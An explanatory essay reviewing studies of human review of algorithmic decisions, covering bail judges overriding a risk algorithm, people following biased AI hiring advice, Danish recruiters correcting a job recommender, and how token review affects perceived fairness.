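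Human review can fail because the reviewer accepts bad advice or overrides good advice. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases and a reviewer changes 20 of its decisions. If the model was right in 15 of those 20, accuracy falls to 70%. When all mistakes are equally bad, review helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. A reviewer who never overrides the model doesn't make its decisions worse, but she leaves its bias in place.

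### Judges who override a bail algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. For each defendant, the judge received risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and some facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and details of the charge. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

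A judge might override the algorithm only because she is more lenient, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss a court date or get arrested again, a misconduct rate of 17.5%. If 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the algorithm's rate is 15%, and the judge's choices added 2.5 percentage points. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did would match its misconduct rate, however many people she released.

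Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so the researchers estimated how often they would have committed misconduct if released by comparing strict and lenient judges, as Arnold's team did in New York. They repeated the estimate for a range of risk scores to cover every judge's release rate.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that figure is imprecise and could plausibly be below half. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, so a special concern about one kind of misconduct doesn't explain them.

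The less accurate judges don't seem to have traded accuracy for racial fairness either. About a third of judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm, measured as the difference in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy were more likely to beat it on this measure too.

### What set the better judges apart

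Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar ages and criminal records. They differed in how they used facts the algorithm didn't use. Worse judges were more likely to jail people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither is much help in predicting misconduct. Better judges gave more weight to violence against an adult and to warnings from court staff, which do help predict it. They also set cash bail less often and required drug treatment or supervision more often. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they put more weight on mental health, addiction and money problems, and less on race. Years of experience made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

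Worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a case in which police had arrested someone for a serious violent crime while that person was on pretrial release, these judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. Better judges showed no clear change. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants, which widened the racial gap in favor of white defendants.

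The division into better and worse judges is rough. The estimates for individual judges were noisy, so the researchers counted a judge as better if she had more than about a 10% chance of beating the algorithm. As a group, these judges had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rates were 3.5 points above it. The differences between the two groups' habits suggest what good judges do, but don't prove that a worse judge would improve by adopting the better judges' habits.

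### People who follow biased hiring advice

Employers also rely on human review. In a survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organizations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without it. This protects applicants only if reviewers correct the tool's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do.

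Researchers asked 528 people online to screen candidates for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the study. These four were equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified and helped to disguise the study's purpose. Anyone who didn't choose him had to favor one group, by picking both of its members and only one from the other.

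The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves to control the bias. Moderately biased advice favored or disfavored white candidates about as strongly as real language models had favored them in a separate test. Severely biased advice always recommended both candidates from one racial group. The table shows how often the advice favored white candidates, and how often participants did after seeing it.

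| Advice | Higher-paid jobs: AI | Higher-paid jobs: people | Lower-paid jobs: AI | Lower-paid jobs: people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias toward non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias toward white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
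| Severe bias toward non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the advice almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. The advice was easy to follow because the candidates were equally good, and participants may have used it to break a tie. A recruiter with a clear favorite might be harder to sway.

Participants who doubted the AI resisted some kinds of biased advice better than others. Among those who said its recommendations had not been important to them, choices hardly changed when severely biased advice matched a familiar stereotype by favoring white men for higher-paid jobs and non-white men for lower-paid ones. When the advice reversed the stereotype, their choices shifted by an average of 49 percentage points. They may have noticed only the kind of bias they expected.

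The experiment also tested a possible remedy. Some participants took a test of implicit bias before screening the candidates, and others took it afterward. Those who took it first were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The university summarized this as a 13% drop in bias, which overstates the evidence. None of the direct comparisons between the two orders was statistically significant, and the reported shift was in people's choices overall, not in how closely they followed the AI.

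### Recruiters who improve on a recommender

Professional recruiters in Denmark did better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyzed 58,765 vacancies handled at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a recommender suggested 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could go through the suggestions before searching the database themselves, or skip them. They usually contacted about 20 people per vacancy. The search system hid candidates' names, photographs and gender.

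Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, a form of conditional demographic parity. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and a ratio below 1 means men had a better chance.

| Who selected the candidates | Women's chance divided by men's |
| --- | --- |
| Recommender alone, counting only its top suggestions | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions first | 0.854 |
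| – people they contacted from the suggestions | 0.791 |
| – people they found in their own later searches | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the recommender achieve more together than separately. But recruiters chose when to consult the recommender, based partly on how hard the vacancy looked and its industry. If they consulted it more often for office jobs than for building work, the combined lists would contain more women even if the suggestions had no effect.

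The recommender's own lists suggest that the vacancies did differ. Its top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters consulted it and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 for those where they didn't. That difference of about 0.03 existed before recruiters did anything, and the advantage to be explained is only 0.041. (The paper's text gives 0.063, but that figure covers only the later searches.) The type of vacancy could therefore account for most of the apparent benefit of combining recruiters with the recommender.

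There is better evidence that recruiters corrected the recommender's list. For the same vacancies, the ratio rose from 0.710 among its top suggestions to 0.791 among the suggested people recruiters contacted. It isn't clear how they did this without seeing anyone's gender, though a work history can give clues. The study also doesn't show whether the contacted women and men were equally suited to the jobs, or who was hired.

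### Why the results differ

The result depends largely on whether the person's judgment was better than the machine's advice when the two differed. The bail algorithm predicted misconduct better than most judges, so their overrides usually did harm. Wilson's team deliberately gave participants biased advice, and they had little reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another. The Danish recommender favored men more than the recruiters did, so the recruiters brought the lists closer to gender parity when they departed from it.

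The studies also made different comparisons. Angelova's team compared the algorithm alone with judges who all had its advice, so the study can't show whether the advice made the judges better or worse.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review what they describe as the first randomized trial of algorithmic advice in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received scores from the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but made about as many mistakes about who would reoffend as judges without the scores. The result was the same across race and gender.

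Algorithmic advice can change decisions without making them more accurate. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, possibly because judges expect less blame for a release that goes badly if the algorithm recommended it.

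Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign that judges rely on algorithms too much. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. Judges' departures from its advice also tended to give Black defendants longer sentences, so overrides can add racial bias as well as error.

### Review that only looks fair

People often consider an algorithm's decision less fair than the same decision from a human. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested whether human review changes this. In two experiments, 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a person, by an algorithm, or by a person who had seen an algorithm's recommendation.

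Adding a human reviewer, even one who did very little, closed the gap in perceived fairness completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token review makes a flawed system look legitimate. If reviewers behaved like Wilson's participants, an employer could pass on nearly all of a tool's bias and still reassure most of the public.

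People's perceptions of an AI system can shift without any change in the system. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries about discrimination in public-sector hiring. People who had first thought about bias in human recruiters saw AI as less of a problem. Public approval is therefore poor evidence that either a machine or its human reviewer is fair.

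### Designing better review

An employer should fix a biased model before relying on people to catch its mistakes. Wilson's participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when the advice was neutral, but when it was even moderately biased, their decisions showed almost the same bias.

It should then audit the final decisions as well as the model's recommendations, since reviewers can remove bias or add it. The best test is to show reviewers the recommendations in randomly chosen cases and withhold them in the rest. Jobindex could show recruiters the suggestions for a random half of its vacancies to test whether seeing them leads to more balanced lists.

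Courts have reason to restrict overrides, but not to ban them. Letting only the best judges override the algorithm would be hard, because Angelova's team couldn't reliably tell how good each judge was, even with about 600 cases per judge. The team instead suggests adding to the algorithm the facts that good judges use, teaching judges which other facts matter, and regularly telling them about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. Nobody tested these changes in that court, though feedback improved people's predictions of violent crime in Lin's experiments.

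Reviewers probably also need time and the freedom to look beyond the machine's list. When Danish recruiters consulted the recommender, the ratio of women's chances to men's rose from 0.73 among the people whose summaries they saw to 0.78 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted. Closer attention may have caused the rise, but the study can't establish this.

An organization that advertises human review should publish how long reviewers spend on a case, how often they override the software, and how often those overrides are right. Chen's participants were reassured by a reviewer who barely looked, so the public needs these figures to tell real review from a formality.
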